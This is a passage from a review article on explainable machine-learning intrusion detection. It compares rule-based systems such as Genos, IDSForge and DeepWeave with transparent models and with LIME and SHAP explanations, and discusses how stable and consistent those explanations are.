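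Li and colleagues also compared Genos's explanations with LIME's. They took flows that the detector had accepted as normal, removed the features each method ranked highest, and checked whether the detector now rejected the flow. On TON-IoT, removing Genos's top three features led to rejection in every case, while more of LIME's top features had to be removed. This is good evidence that the features matter to the detector, although removing features can also make a flow look abnormal simply by making it unrealistic.

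Genos reportedly takes 0.168 microseconds per explanation, and LIME takes 478 microseconds. Genos should be much faster because it only has to look up a rule it has already extracted. But Muhammad and colleagues measured 2.3 seconds for LIME, almost 5,000 times longer, so the exact ratio between Genos and LIME is doubtful.

Besides using its rules as explanations, Genos installs them in a programmable network switch, where they replace the original detector and check traffic at about 100 gigabits per second. Because the rules now make the decisions, an analyst can see the actual reason for an alarm by reading the rule that matched, even where the rules disagree with the original model. The important questions are then how well the rules detect attacks and whether a detector that learns its rules directly from the data would do as well.

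## The case for detectors that are transparent themselves

Genos extracts rules from a detector and then runs them in the detector's place. Training a readable detector from the start would be simpler, provided it catches as many attacks.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, gave the best-known argument for building transparent models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). An explanation that matched a model on every input could replace the model. If people still need the model, the explanation must be wrong for some inputs. If it is wrong for one input in ten, a reader can't tell which one, and so can't rely on it for any. Rudin concludes that people should build readable models for high-stakes decisions, such as whether to grant parole, instead of explaining opaque ones.

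The argument is stronger against surrogates such as extracted rules, which make their own predictions, than against attributions. TreeSHAP's scores are exact values of a narrowly defined quantity, and they can be true of a model without reproducing it. But Rudin also objects that explanations often leave out too much to be useful, as with the two detectors that had the same Shapley values although only one needed a rare port.

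In security, the main advantage of a transparent detector is that the explanation the analyst sees is the computation that raised the alarm, so nobody has to estimate its fidelity. The analyst can confirm it by checking the flow's values against the rule's conditions. If a rule keeps flagging a harmless nightly backup, an operator can change the detector by editing the rule, whereas editing a rule extracted from a neural network doesn't change the network. A transparent detector can still be wrong, for example if it has learned a quirk of its laboratory training data.

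### Trees, additive models and maps

A decision tree asks a series of questions about a flow, such as whether its SYN error rate is above 0.5. Each answer leads to another question or to a verdict. The training software chooses questions that separate attacks from normal traffic, often using the Gini impurity,

$$G=1-p^2-(1-p)^2$$

where $p$ is the share of attacks in a group of flows. A group of 100 flows with 50 attacks has an impurity of 0.5. If a question divides it into 50 flows with 45 attacks and 50 flows with 5, each half has an impurity of 0.18. The software tries many features and thresholds, keeps the split with the lowest average impurity, and repeats the process within each half.

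The analyst reads the flow's path through the tree, for example "SYN error rate above 0.5, more than 100 recent connections, no bytes received". Unlike a list of SHAP scores, the path shows the thresholds and the combination of conditions. It may also include conditions that made no difference, since every flow goes through the tests near the root, even when either result would have led to the same verdict.

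An additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the values. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a modern version that can also include tables for selected pairs of features:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=\beta_0+\sum_i f_i(x_i)+\sum_{(i,j)}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Here $P$ is the probability of an attack, $\beta_0$ is a constant, $f_i$ is the curve for feature $i$, and $f_{ij}$ is the table for a pair. The software builds the curves from many small trees that each use only one feature. Suppose the constant is −4 and the curves give the SYN flood from the first section +3 for its SYN error rate, +2.5 for its 138 recent connections and +0.5 for carrying no data. The total is 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88.

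The analyst sees a bar chart much like SHAP's, but the bars show the numbers the model itself added up to get the score. For the two-sign detector, a pair table would also show the extra rise in the score when both signs are present. An EBM with only pairs can't represent a pattern that depends on three features jointly, and the number of possible tables grows quickly with the number of features.

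A self-organising map (SOM) compares a flow with a grid of typical examples. Ables, Kirby and colleagues (2022), in *Creating an Explainable Intrusion Detection System Using Self Organizing Maps*, trained grids of 18 by 18 units on NSL-KDD and CIC-IDS-2017. Each unit holds one value per feature, random at first. The algorithm picks a training flow, finds the closest unit, called the best matching unit, and moves that unit and its neighbours towards the flow:

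$$w_i\leftarrow w_i-\lambda\,(w_i-x_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is the unit's value for feature $i$, $x_i$ is the flow's value, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the step, which shrinks during training. Similar flows end up in the same part of the grid. A new flow gets its label from its best matching unit.

The analyst can look at a map of the clusters, a heat map for each feature, and a chart of how far the flow is from its best matching unit on each feature. Ables and colleagues treat the features with the smallest distance as the most important, which can be misleading. Suppose a flow has a duration of 0.5 and a byte count of 0.9, both scaled from 0 to 1. A malicious unit is at 0.5 and 0.7, and a benign unit is at 0.5 and 0.2. The flow is closer to the malicious unit, so it is labeled malicious, and the chart would rank duration first because its distance is zero. But both units have the same duration,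 so only the byte count affected the label. Even a transparent detector can come with a poor explanation if the summary added to it doesn't reflect how it chose the label.

The SOM's accuracy was also modest. Its F1 score was 91.0% on NSL-KDD and 80.0% on CIC-IDS-2017, where it flagged 22.5% of benign traffic. In the earlier example of a million flows with 10,000 attacks, that rate would produce about 223,000 false alarms. Ables and colleagues point to class imbalance, which left only 14% of the units with a malicious label, and say they aimed to demonstrate explainability rather than maximize accuracy.

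### IDSForge: a network that produces rules

Two designs from October 2026 try to combine the flexibility of neural networks with readable rules. Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *IDSForge*, use a network to produce the rules but leave it out of detection. Like Genos, IDSForge describes normal traffic and flags everything else, but it does not extract its rules from an existing detector. It works as follows:

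1. For each benign training flow, the network outputs a lower and an upper bound for each of eight features, such as packet length. It can also leave a feature unconstrained. The bounds form a box around the flow. If an HTTPS connection sends 14 forward packets and its packets average 512 bytes, for instance, its box might run from 9 to 22 packets and from 430 to 610 bytes.
2. A compiler pools the boxes for each destination server and rewrites them as a smaller set that accepts exactly the same flows.
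3. Suricata, a widely used intrusion detection engine, loads the boxes as rules. A flow that fits none of its server's boxes raises an alert.
4. The analyst sees the nearest box and the bounds that the flow broke.

The difficulty lies in the size of the boxes. If they are too small, they reject harmless variations, and if they are too large, they admit attacks. The training objective has five terms, and two of them pull in opposite directions:

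$$-\sum_j\log(u_j-l_j)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{V}{N+\varepsilon}$$

Here $l_j$ and $u_j$ are the bounds for feature $j$, $V$ is the volume of the box, $N$ is the number of benign flows inside it, and $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. The first term becomes large when a box shrinks to a point. The second penalises boxes that are large relative to the number of benign flows they contain. The network must also reconstruct the original flow from random points in the box, which keeps the box close to the traffic it came from.

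Fu and colleagues tested IDSForge on six public datasets. The table compares its F1 scores with those of ContraMTD and ET-BERT. ContraMTD is the strongest of the anomaly detectors that, like IDSForge, learn only from benign traffic. ET-BERT is a Transformer that reads packet bytes and learns from labelled attacks.

| Dataset | IDSForge | ContraMTD | ET-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | 99.65% | 94.14% | 99.63% |
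| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 99.89% | 94.82% | 97.49% |
| CIC-UNSW-NB15 | 98.97% | 94.17% | 94.89% |
| TON-IoT | 99.48% | 93.42% | 98.36% |
| Kitsune | 99.15% | 92.19% | 97.69% |
| CICIoT2023 | 98.79% | 92.88% | 96.72% |

These scores come from test sets with equal numbers of benign and malicious flows, which makes every detector look better than it would where attacks are rare. On CIC-IDS2017, IDSForge caught 99.64% of attacks and accepted 99.66% of benign flows. At those rates, if a million flows included 10,000 attacks, it would raise about 3,400 false alarms and 9,964 true ones, so about a quarter of its alarms would be false. That is still far better than the SOM. When Fu and colleagues replayed recorded traffic through Suricata, F1 fell by 0.69 to 2.11 points, mainly because Suricata has to compute features while a flow is still in progress.

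The fidelity of IDSForge's rules is 100% by definition. Fu and colleagues compared this with the fidelity of four explainers applied to an autoencoder. The best, a rule extractor called SCD-Tree, agreed with the autoencoder on 92.83% to 94.75% of flows. LIME agreed on less than 16%, but the test was unfair to LIME because they merged its local models into one global classifier to get a verdict for every flow. The result is weak evidence of how well each local model fits near its own flow.

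### How much of IDSForge remains opaque

IDSForge raises alerts without using a neural network, so its decisions are fully readable. The origin of its rules is less clear. The only explanation for why a bound is 610 bytes rather than 650 is in the weights and training data of the network that produced it. An algorithm also sets a decision tree's thresholds, but anyone can recompute the impurity to see why it chose them.

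The size of the ruleset is a bigger obstacle. IDSForge needed 15,850 rules for CIC-IDS2017, which would take about 44 hours to read at ten seconds each. However, an operator responsible for one server can read just that server's rules, and an analyst with one alarm needs only the nearest rule.

The nearest rule is also only part of the reason for an alert. A flow triggers an alert when it fails every rule for its server, and the analyst sees the rule that the flow came closest to satisfying. This shows how the flow differs from similar normal traffic, but it does not identify the type of attack or show that the flow is malicious.

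Updates create another risk. When more than 1% of the traffic that operators have verified turns out to be false alarms, IDSForge retrains its network on those flows and on artificial ones drawn from the existing rules. Fu and colleagues prove that a flow the detector accepted before an update stays accepted afterwards. This prevents old false alarms from returning, but an attack that someone mistakes for a false alarm can also gain lasting access. Fu and colleagues plan to protect the update process against manipulated feedback. In the meantime, an operator can delete a bad rule by hand, which would not be possible if the mistake were stored in a network's weights.

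### DeepWeave: a network that has to agree with rules

*DEEPWEAVE* (Saad, Bardhi and colleagues, 2026) keeps a neural network in the detector and combines its prediction with rules about known types of attack, such as "destination port 21 or 22, and a certain minimum segment size" for password guessing.

To build the rules, the system looks for features whose values differ between an attack and benign traffic. It sets thresholds at chosen percentiles of the benign values, such as the 99.5th, and joins up to three conditions into a candidate rule. It then tests each candidate on separate data and gives it a role:

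- **Sufficient.** At least 90% of the flows that match are the attack in question, and at most 1.5% of benign flows match.
- **Helper.** The rule covers at least 35% of the attack's flows and matches at most 5% of benign ones.
- **Disqualifier.** The rule reliably points to a different class, so it counts against this one.

A logic program combines the rules with the network's output, and the user chooses how. In Guarded mode, the support for attack type $c$ is

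$$C_c=N^c\wedge(S^c\vee H^c)$$

where $N^c$ is the network's prediction, $S^c$ is a sufficient rule and $H^c$ is a helper rule. The network and at least one rule have to agree. In Anchored mode, a sufficient rule can raise an alert alone, while a helper rule needs the network's support. The conditions and predictions are probabilities rather than strict yes-or-no values, so a flow just short of a threshold can partly satisfy a rule.

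Saad and colleagues tested the system on flows from CIC-IDS2017, and on both packet data and combined packet and flow data from CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The table gives results for the CIC-IDS2017 flows. Macro-F1 averages the F1 score over all classes, so a rare attack counts as much as a common one.

| Detector | 50 examples per attack | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWeave, Guarded | 0.849 | 0.921 | 0.925 |
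| Its neural network alone | 0.595 | 0.789 | About 0.79 |
| Its rules alone | 0.584 | 0.603 | 0.664 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.574 | 0.825 | 0.936 |

The combination does much better than either part when labelled examples are scarce, but gradient boosting overtakes it at 10,000 examples. The advantage at 50 examples is also smaller than it looks because, as Saad and colleagues acknowledge, the rules came from a larger pool of labelled traffic that the other detectors did not get.

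They also removed by hand any rules that relied on known quirks of the datasets. Much may depend on choosing good rules. A fully automated run generated 19,326 candidates, kept 12 and reached a macro-F1 of only 0.43, compared with 0.84 for the existing rules. Two language models did better when they proposed combinations from a fixed list of conditions, with seven rules from Codex reaching 0.77 and ten from Claude reaching 0.70. Each of these results comes from a single run, so the ranking is tentative.

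### How much of DeepWeave remains opaque

In Guarded mode, DeepWeave can link every alert to a rule. Saad and colleagues found that when they removed the conditions in that rule, the probability of the predicted class fell to 0.11. This confirms that the rule affects the prediction, as the formula requires. But the network must also flag the flow, and the rule does not explain why it did. When two flows match the same rule and only one raises an alert, the difference lies in the network.

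Anchored mode guarantees less than Guarded mode but can give more complete reasons. Sufficient rules alone supported about three-quarters of its alerts, so an analyst could check those without considering the network. The remaining quarter needed neural evidence to complete the clause. An operator who wants every alert to have a named rule would choose Guarded mode, while one who wants as many fully readable alerts as possible might prefer Anchored.

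The network can also account for a larger share of alerts as training data grows. On CIC-IDS2017 flows, sufficient rules accounted for 84.5% of attack alerts with five training examples per attack, but 46.3% with 500. Missed attacks are even harder to explain, because a benign verdict in Guarded mode depends on the network's prediction and the absence of a sufficient rule for any attack, which may leave no condition to read.

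One sufficient rule for denial of service requires destination port 80 and a FIN flag. It belongs to a group of rules that was right 99% of the time on test data. Port 80 is the standard port for unencrypted web traffic, and a FIN packet is the normal way to close a TCP connection, so on many real networks the rule would match ordinary web browsing. Saad and colleagues warn that port values in particular reflect the recorded traffic and may not carry over to other networks. Because the rule is readable, an analyst could spot the problem in seconds. The problem also gives reason to doubt that the 99% accuracy would hold outside the test data.

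### Does transparency cost detection?

Rudin calls it a myth that a readable model must be less accurate. She argues that for structured data with meaningful features, simple and complex classifiers often perform about equally well after careful data preparation. Many models usually fit such data almost equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be simple. Khan and colleagues, however, claimed that transparent models do very poorly at intrusion detection when there are many features.

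The fairest comparisons come from studies that trained both kinds of model on the same data. The last two rows use 10,000 labelled examples per attack.

| Study and task | Transparent | Opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Nadeem and colleagues: CTU-13, attack or not (balanced accuracy) | Nine-node tree 83.6% | Gradient boosting 86.4% |
| Muhammad and colleagues: UNSW-NB15 (accuracy) | Tree 85% | Neural network about 90% |
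| Fu and colleagues: CIC-IDS2017, attack or not, eight features (F1) | Tree 99.4%, logistic regression 83.2% | Transformer 96.3% |
| Saad and colleagues: CIC-IDS2017 flows, type of attack (macro-F1) | Tree 0.853, rules 0.664 | Gradient boosting 0.936, random forest 0.891, neural network about 0.79 |
| Saad and colleagues: CSE-CIC-IDS2018 packets, type of attack (macro-F1) | Tree 0.928, rules 0.842 | Random forest 0.992, gradient boosting 0.949, neural network 0.869 |

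Khan and colleagues' claim is too strong. A single tree beat the neural network in three of the four comparisons between the two. But Fu and colleagues' Transformer may be a weak baseline, because Transformers are designed for long sequences and this one had only eight numbers as input. In the comparisons by Saad and colleagues, the networks had no more labelled data than the tree.

Ensembles of trees beat the single tree in every comparison, by two to eight points. These gaps are uncertain because the tree's score on CIC-IDS2017 flows varied by about 0.10 between training samples. But the tree also flagged 2.9% of benign flows on average, against 0.5% for the random forest. Among 990,000 benign flows, that is about 28,700 false alarms instead of 5,000. An analyst might reasonably prefer the forest with TreeSHAP for this reason.

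Transparent models also vary widely in performance. In Fu and colleagues' test, logistic regression scored 16 points below the tree, probably because a feature's normal values often lie between attack values, and a single weight per feature can't express that. An EBM's curves can express this pattern, but unfortunately none of these studies included an EBM. EBMs are built by boosting, like the models that did best, so they seem a promising way to get most of those models' accuracy in a readable form.

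The two results for trees on CIC-IDS2017, 99.4% and 0.853, are compatible. Fu and colleagues trained on nine-tenths of a very large dataset and only classified flows as attacks or not, while Saad and colleagues used far fewer examples and classified flows by type. When Saad and colleagues' tree only had to detect attacks, its F1 score was 0.966. How much performance a transparent detector loses therefore depends on the amount of labelled data and how detailed the classification has to be.

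### Parity on an easy test

Defenders of opaque models can reply that a tie on these datasets proves little. Subasi, Cree and colleagues (2024) found in *A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection* that trees performed about as well as a small neural network on two datasets, and concluded that the available datasets are easy enough for trees. If almost any method can score 99%, the test can't show which would do better on harder traffic. Some datasets also contain shortcuts like those that TRUSTEE exposed, which a tree can exploit as easily as a network can.

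This reply undermines the case for neural networks just as much, because if the benchmarks can't show that a tree is good enough for live traffic, they can't show that a neural network is better there either. Someone who wants to give up readability for accuracy should have evidence that the gain in accuracy holds on live traffic.

Evidence on how detectors cope with a change of network is limited. Saad and colleagues trained DeepWeave on the office network traffic of CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and tested it on traffic from connected devices. With no labelled examples from the new network, it did 14% better than a neural network alone. This suggests that rules may carry over better than learned weights, but both datasets came from test networks, and the comparison did not include a plain decision tree.

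The reply is stronger for raw bytes and code. A tree can use the SYN error rate because an expert decided to calculate it. Given raw packets, the tree would have to use conditions such as "byte 57 is greater than 112", which nobody can interpret. It would also miss a malicious sequence that appeared a few bytes later than in training, whereas a convolutional network can recognize the sequence in any position. Rudin's claim about accuracy concerns data with meaningful features, so it does not cover this case.

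With just eight features, IDSForge matched or beat the byte-reading ET-BERT on all six datasets, so reading bytes brought no clear benefit there. Many of the attacks in these datasets, such as floods and port scans, show up in the timing and volume of traffic. An exploit hidden in a normal-looking session may not show up there, and Fu and colleagues list payload inspection as future work.

### Large, obscure and public rules

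Large trees, like large rulesets, are harder for an auditor to review than for an analyst to use. In a balanced tree with 1,024 leaves, an analyst can trace how one flow was classified by reading ten conditions, but an auditor who wants to know everything the tree might flag has to consider all 1,024 paths.

Readable conditions can also refer to obscure features. DeepWeave's rule for port scans combines a high rate of backward packets with a "default forward-window tier". A network engineer may recognize the second part as a range of values for the TCP window, which limits how much data the other side can send before waiting for an acknowledgement. Many analysts would not recognize it, and even an engineer might struggle to explain why it indicates a scan. Calculated features such as the variance of packet lengths are also hard to connect to an attacker's actions.

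Finally, published rules may help attackers. Fu and colleagues prove that the distance from a flow to the nearest rule equals the smallest change that would get the flow accepted, and the explanation lists the features to change. If the nearest rule allows a mean packet length of up to 860 bytes and an attack uses 900, the attacker can send slightly smaller packets. Defenders can also use this distance to find attacks that would be easy to disguise. They can keep the rules private, although outside auditors would then lose much of the benefit.

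Saad and colleagues' robustness test suggests that readable rules are not necessarily easier to evade. They simulated attackers who delay packets, pad them or add dummy ones. These changes succeeded for 23.1% of attack flows against the rules alone, 31.3% against the neural network and 36.6% against Guarded mode. Averaged over attack types, so that common types do not dominate, the rates were 10.0%, 47.3% and 25.3% respectively. The rules held up best because they rely mainly on ports, flags and protocols, which these attackers could not change. Someone guessing SSH passwords, for example, usually has to connect to port 22 whether or not the rule is public. The simulation altered flow features directly instead of generating real packets, so it does not show how well the rules would resist an attacker who had read them and designed an attack to evade them.

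## Whether explanations repeat, and agree with one another

Retraining a decision tree on the same traffic with a different random seed can produce different rules. Running LIME twice on the same alarm can produce different scores. Critics cite both as evidence that explanations are unstable, but in the first case the detector itself changed, and in the second only the explainer's random draws did. Four kinds of variation are easy to confuse:

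| What changes between two explanations | Main cause | What the difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing except the random draws | Too few samples | An error in the explanation |
| The explainer's settings | The scores measure something different | A problem if nobody can justify the settings |
| The explainer | Different definitions of importance | Both may be right, or at least one may be wrong |
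| The model, retrained to similar accuracy | The two models may use different features | Often a real difference between the models |

### Running the same explainer twice

LIME and KernelSHAP estimate fixed quantities from samples, so if two runs on the same model and input differ, at least one is wrong. Warnecke and colleagues found that two runs of a sampling-based explainer shared at most half of their top features on average.

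More samples reduce the error. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, proved this for a version of LIME applied to a linear model. With probability at least $1-\eta$, the coefficients $\hat\beta$ from one run satisfy

$$\|\hat\beta-\beta\|\le C\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\eta)}{n}}$$

where $\beta$ is a fixed set of coefficients, $n$ is the number of altered inputs, and $C$ depends on the model, the number of features and LIME's settings. As $n$ grows, every run therefore approaches the same explanation.

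A ranking can need many more samples to stabilize than the scores do. Suppose two features have true coefficients of 0.10 and 0.09, and LIME's estimate of each varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.02. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, LIME ranks the two in the wrong order 36% of the time. Using four times as many samples reduces this to 24%, and getting below 5% takes about 22 times the original number. An analyst who sees only the top ten features may therefore see the list change between runs because the tenth and eleventh are nearly tied, even if the top three stay the same.

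### The width of LIME's neighbourhood

Even with unlimited samples, LIME's explanation depends on its settings. For tables of numbers, LIME's standard software divides each feature's values into four bins, each holding a quarter of the training data. To create an altered input, it picks a bin at random for each feature and draws a value from that bin. The feature's switch is on if the new value falls in the same bin as the original.

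The coefficient therefore compares values inside the original's bin with values outside it. For a linear model, the formula that Garreau and von Luxburg derive amounts to

$$\beta_j=a_j\,(m_{\text{in}}-m_{\text{out}})$$

where $a_j$ is the model's true weight for feature $j$, and $m_{\text{in}}$ and $m_{\text{out}}$ are the feature's weighted average values inside and outside the bin. Both averages depend on the width of the neighbourhood.

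Suppose a feature has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the training data. A flow has a value of 0.5, which falls in the bin from 0 to 0.67, and the detector's score rises with the feature. The coefficient is $0.32a_j$ with a neighbourhood width of 2, zero with a width of 0.70, and $-0.11a_j$ with a width of 0.5. In the wide neighbourhood, most of the values outside the bin are lower than those inside it. In the narrow one, which centres more closely on 0.5, more of them are higher. The analyst would therefore see the feature count towards an attack at the largest width, not count at the middle one, and count against an attack at the smallest, even though the detector hasn't changed.

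Garreau and von Luxburg found the same effect in an experiment with a model that computed $10x_1-10x_2$ and ignored eight other features. With a width of 1, LIME gave the first two features coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, although the model depends on them equally strongly. With a width of 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation.

That analysis measures the distance between inputs by their feature values, whereas the standard software counts how many switches are off. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) studied the standard version for numerical features. They found that it ignores features the model doesn't use, apart from sampling noise, but that coefficients can be zero at certain kernel widths even for features the model does use.

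They also proved that, with enough samples, the explanation depends only on which bin each value falls in. Suppose one flow lasts 20 seconds and another two hours, both durations fall in the top-quarter bin, and the flows otherwise match. LIME then gives them the same explanation, even if the detector flags only the longer one. A slight change in duration that crosses a bin boundary can also change the explanation completely. Repeating LIME until its scores settle solves neither problem.

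### Background data and correlated features

SHAP has a similar setting in its background data, the reference flows that supply values for missing features. Take the two-sign detector from the first section, and suppose that none of the background flows has unanswered SYN packets and a share $p$ of them goes to a rare port. The interventional Shapley values for a flow with both signs are then

$$\phi_{\text{SYN}}=0.45+0.25p,\qquad \phi_{\text{port}}=0.35-0.35p$$

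If no background flow goes to a rare port, the values are 0.45 and 0.35, as before. If 80% of background flows do, the values are 0.65 and 0.07. The port's value falls because the port hardly distinguishes this flow from the background. Each pair correctly describes how the flow differs from the chosen reference traffic. This variation counts against SHAP only if a team can't say why it chose that traffic, or doesn't tell the analyst.

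The random choice of background flows matters less in this example. If 10% of a network's flows go to rare ports, a random sample of 100 flows will typically contain between 7 and 13 of them, which changes the port's score by about 0.01 either way. A detector with many features and strong interactions between them could be more sensitive to the choice of sample.

Correlated features cause a different kind of variation. Suppose a flow record contains two byte counts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that are always equal. A detector that computes $x_1$, one that computes $x_2$ and one that computes $\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2$ give identical scores for all real traffic. Retraining may produce any of them, since all three fit the data equally well.

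Interventional SHAP would give all the credit to the first count, all of it to the second, or half to each, correctly reflecting what each detector computes. Conditional SHAP would give half to each in all three cases, because knowing one count reveals the other. Its scores are more consistent, but they don't show which count the detector uses. This matters if the sensor that supplies one count breaks or an attacker learns to falsify that count.

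### When explainers disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied how often explainers disagree and what people do about it. They interviewed 25 data scientists who use explainers at work. Of these, 22 almost always apply several explainers to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. All but one said the raw scores of different explainers are not comparable, so they look at the top features, their order and their signs.

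Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Suppose LIME ranks SYN error rate first, port second and duration third, while SHAP swaps the first two and gives duration the opposite sign.

| Measure | What has to match | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | The feature is in both top lists | 1.00 |
| Rank agreement | It also has the same position | 0.33 |
| Sign agreement | It is in both lists with the same sign | 0.67 |
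| Signed rank agreement | Both position and sign match | 0.00 |
| Rank correlation | The overall order, from −1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Each pair of features is in the same order | 0.67 |

The same two explanations can agree perfectly or not at all, depending on the measure. Two explanations can also score high by chance when a dataset has few features. One of Krishna and colleagues' datasets, on the risk that defendants will reoffend, has only seven features, and they compared the top five. Two lists of five features picked at random from those seven would have an average feature agreement of 0.71.

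They compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on two tabular datasets, news articles and images. They ran the sampling methods until more samples made little difference. With seven features, KernelSHAP could query all 128 coalitions, which removed its sampling error. Random sampling therefore can't explain most of the disagreement.

For the neural network trained on the defendants' data, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for several predictions. Agreement was worse on the news articles, where most pairs of explainers put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. But on images, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored whole patches instead of single pixels.

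Plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and IG agreed with a method that multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. Explainers from different pairs mostly disagreed, which is predictable because plain gradients ignore how far a feature is from its baseline.

An example from Subasi and colleagues shows how far apart such definitions can be. A model computes the chance of an attack as

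$$0.9\cdot[T>7]+0.1\,H$$

where $T$ is traffic density from 0 to 10, $H$ is the share of recent weeks with an attack, and the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Judged by its weight, density matters far more. Judged by the gradient, only recent attacks matter, because a small change in density has no effect except right at 7. Both rankings are correct, so an analyst needs to know which one the software shows.

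Krishna and colleagues did not test any security tasks, but Bhusal, Shin and colleagues (2023) also found large differences when they applied nine explainers to system logs, malware and manipulated images (*SoK: Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics for Interpretability, Trustworthiness, and Usability*).

Practitioners have no agreed way to choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In about a third of cases people preferred a method for its theory or publication date, and in another third they chose the explanation that matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition is risky when checking whether a model has learned something unexpected. Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% of responses showed either arbitrary rules of thumb or no way to resolve disagreements, but this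 figure comes from only 14 people who had met the problem at work, two of whom used a measure such as fidelity.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that their explainers agree, with the developer choosing how much weight to give agreement. This could reduce confusion, but two explainers can agree and both be wrong. The training also changes the model, so it can't show which of two explanations of an existing detector is right.

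### The sceptical case from two datasets

Subasi and colleagues make the strongest case against feature scores in intrusion detection. They used two datasets:

- **5G traffic:** 1,215,890 flows from a 5G test network, 39% of them benign, with 91 features. The attacks are floods, slow denial-of-service attacks and port scans.
- **UDP-lag traffic:** 674,463 flows from a collection of denial-of-service attacks, with 77 features. Only 4,016 flows are benign.

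A detector that flagged everything in the UDP-lag data would be 99.4% accurate. Subasi and colleagues therefore also report the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC),

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

where $TP$ and $TN$ are the numbers of correctly flagged attacks and correctly accepted benign flows, $FP$ is the number of false alarms, and $FN$ is the number of missed attacks. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that flags everything scores 0 under their convention.

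The three trained models were a decision tree, a small neural network and a ridge classifier, which is a linear model that penalizes large weights. The scores are averages over ten runs.

| Dataset and measure | Decision tree | Neural network | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5G, accuracy | 99.96% | 99.96% | 99.13% |
| 5G, MCC | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.982 |
| UDP-lag, accuracy | 99.996% | 99.98% | 99.94% |
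| UDP-lag, MCC | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.944 |

They then ranked the features with SHAP and with permutation importance, the shuffling test that Muhammad and colleagues also used. For the tree and the ridge classifier, they added the models' own importance scores.

On the 5G data, the rankings were fairly consistent. The tree and the ridge classifier always had "Seq" and "sTtl" as their top two features, and the neural network also ranked "Seq" first. On the UDP-lag data, the top features changed with the model, the ranking method and the random seed. Retraining the network with a different batch size, optimizer or split of the data also changed its top features. Only one top feature was the same in the network with all three changes as in the network with only a different optimizer. These networks' scores differed by at most 0.1% on the usual measures and 2% on MCC.

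Rankings also changed when Subasi and colleagues removed highly correlated features from the UDP-lag data and retrained the models. They removed 30 of the 77 features, each of which had a correlation of at least 0.95 with another feature. A removed feature can't appear in the new ranking, and their description suggests that they removed both members of each correlated pair. If so, the new models had to use other information, and different scores were to be expected.

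Their most original test, the "cross-explanation", checks whether features that matter to one classifier are useful to another. They took the top three features from one ranking, trained a new decision tree on only those three, and counted the set as transferable if the tree reached an MCC of 0.95. Only one of five sets transferred on the 5G data, and four of 11 on the UDP-lag data.

Subasi and colleagues conclude that feature scores have "no tangible practical value" for security experts, even when they come from a transparent model. They recommend research on prototypes, which compare a flow with typical examples, and on counterfactuals, which show how the flow would have to differ for the model to classify it differently.

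### What a failed transfer means

The results show that equally accurate detectors can have very different feature scores, but they don't show that the scores are false. Training with a new random seed produces a new tree or network, and Subasi and colleagues note that their trees did differ. A tree's own importance scores are computed directly from its splits, without sampling, so they can change between seeds only if the tree changes.

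For the neural networks, the cause could be the explainer, the model or both. Explaining one saved network several times could isolate the explainer's effect, and explaining several retrained networks with the explainer's random draws fixed could isolate the model's. Subasi and colleagues report neither test.

*Beyond Detection Accuracy* (Tolay, 2026) provides direct evidence that good models can use different features. An XGBoost detector for attacks on connected devices relied heavily on a feature called "Number", according to its built-in importance scores. When Tolay removed the feature and retrained the detector, its F1 score on a test set with equal numbers of attacks and benign flows fell only from 0.98365 to 0.98363. An explanation that ranks "Number" first may therefore be correct for the original detector, even though the retrained detector does about as well without it.

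The cross-explanation test has other weaknesses. A detector may spread its decision over 20 features, so its true top three may not be enough for another model. The top three may also be near-copies of one another, such as three measures of packet length, and so provide little more information than one alone. On the UDP-lag data, the ridge classifier scored only 0.944 with all 77 features, so a new tree using its top three could easily fall short of 0.95.

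The 5G result is especially weak evidence of inconsistency. Four of the five feature sets came from trees and a ridge classifier, and at least three of those four failed even though all four had the same top two features out of three. A false explanation could also pass, because an explainer could name a feature that the detector ignores but that a new tree could use to separate attacks from benign traffic well.

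Whether the variation matters depends on what the reader wants to know. An analyst investigating an alarm needs the reason the deployed detector raised it, and that reason remains true even if a retrained detector would have had a different one. The path through a deployed tree is exactly how it classified the flow, so Subasi and colleagues overstate the problem when they argue that inconsistency cancels out even the value of a tree's rules.

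Their criticism is much stronger when people use scores to learn about attacks. If five equally good detectors rely on five different sets of features, a SHAP chart from one of them can't show what distinguishes UDP-lag attacks in general. Many of the IDS studies that publish such charts explain only one trained model. If an organization retrains its detector every week, its analysts may also have to get used to new explanations each time.

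The consistent scores on the 5G data could be more useful than Subasi and colleagues allow. The feature name "Seq" suggests a sequence number. If it reflects the order in which the researchers recorded the flows, the detectors learned a shortcut, and SHAP identified it every time. A developer could then remove the feature.

### The cost of exact explanations

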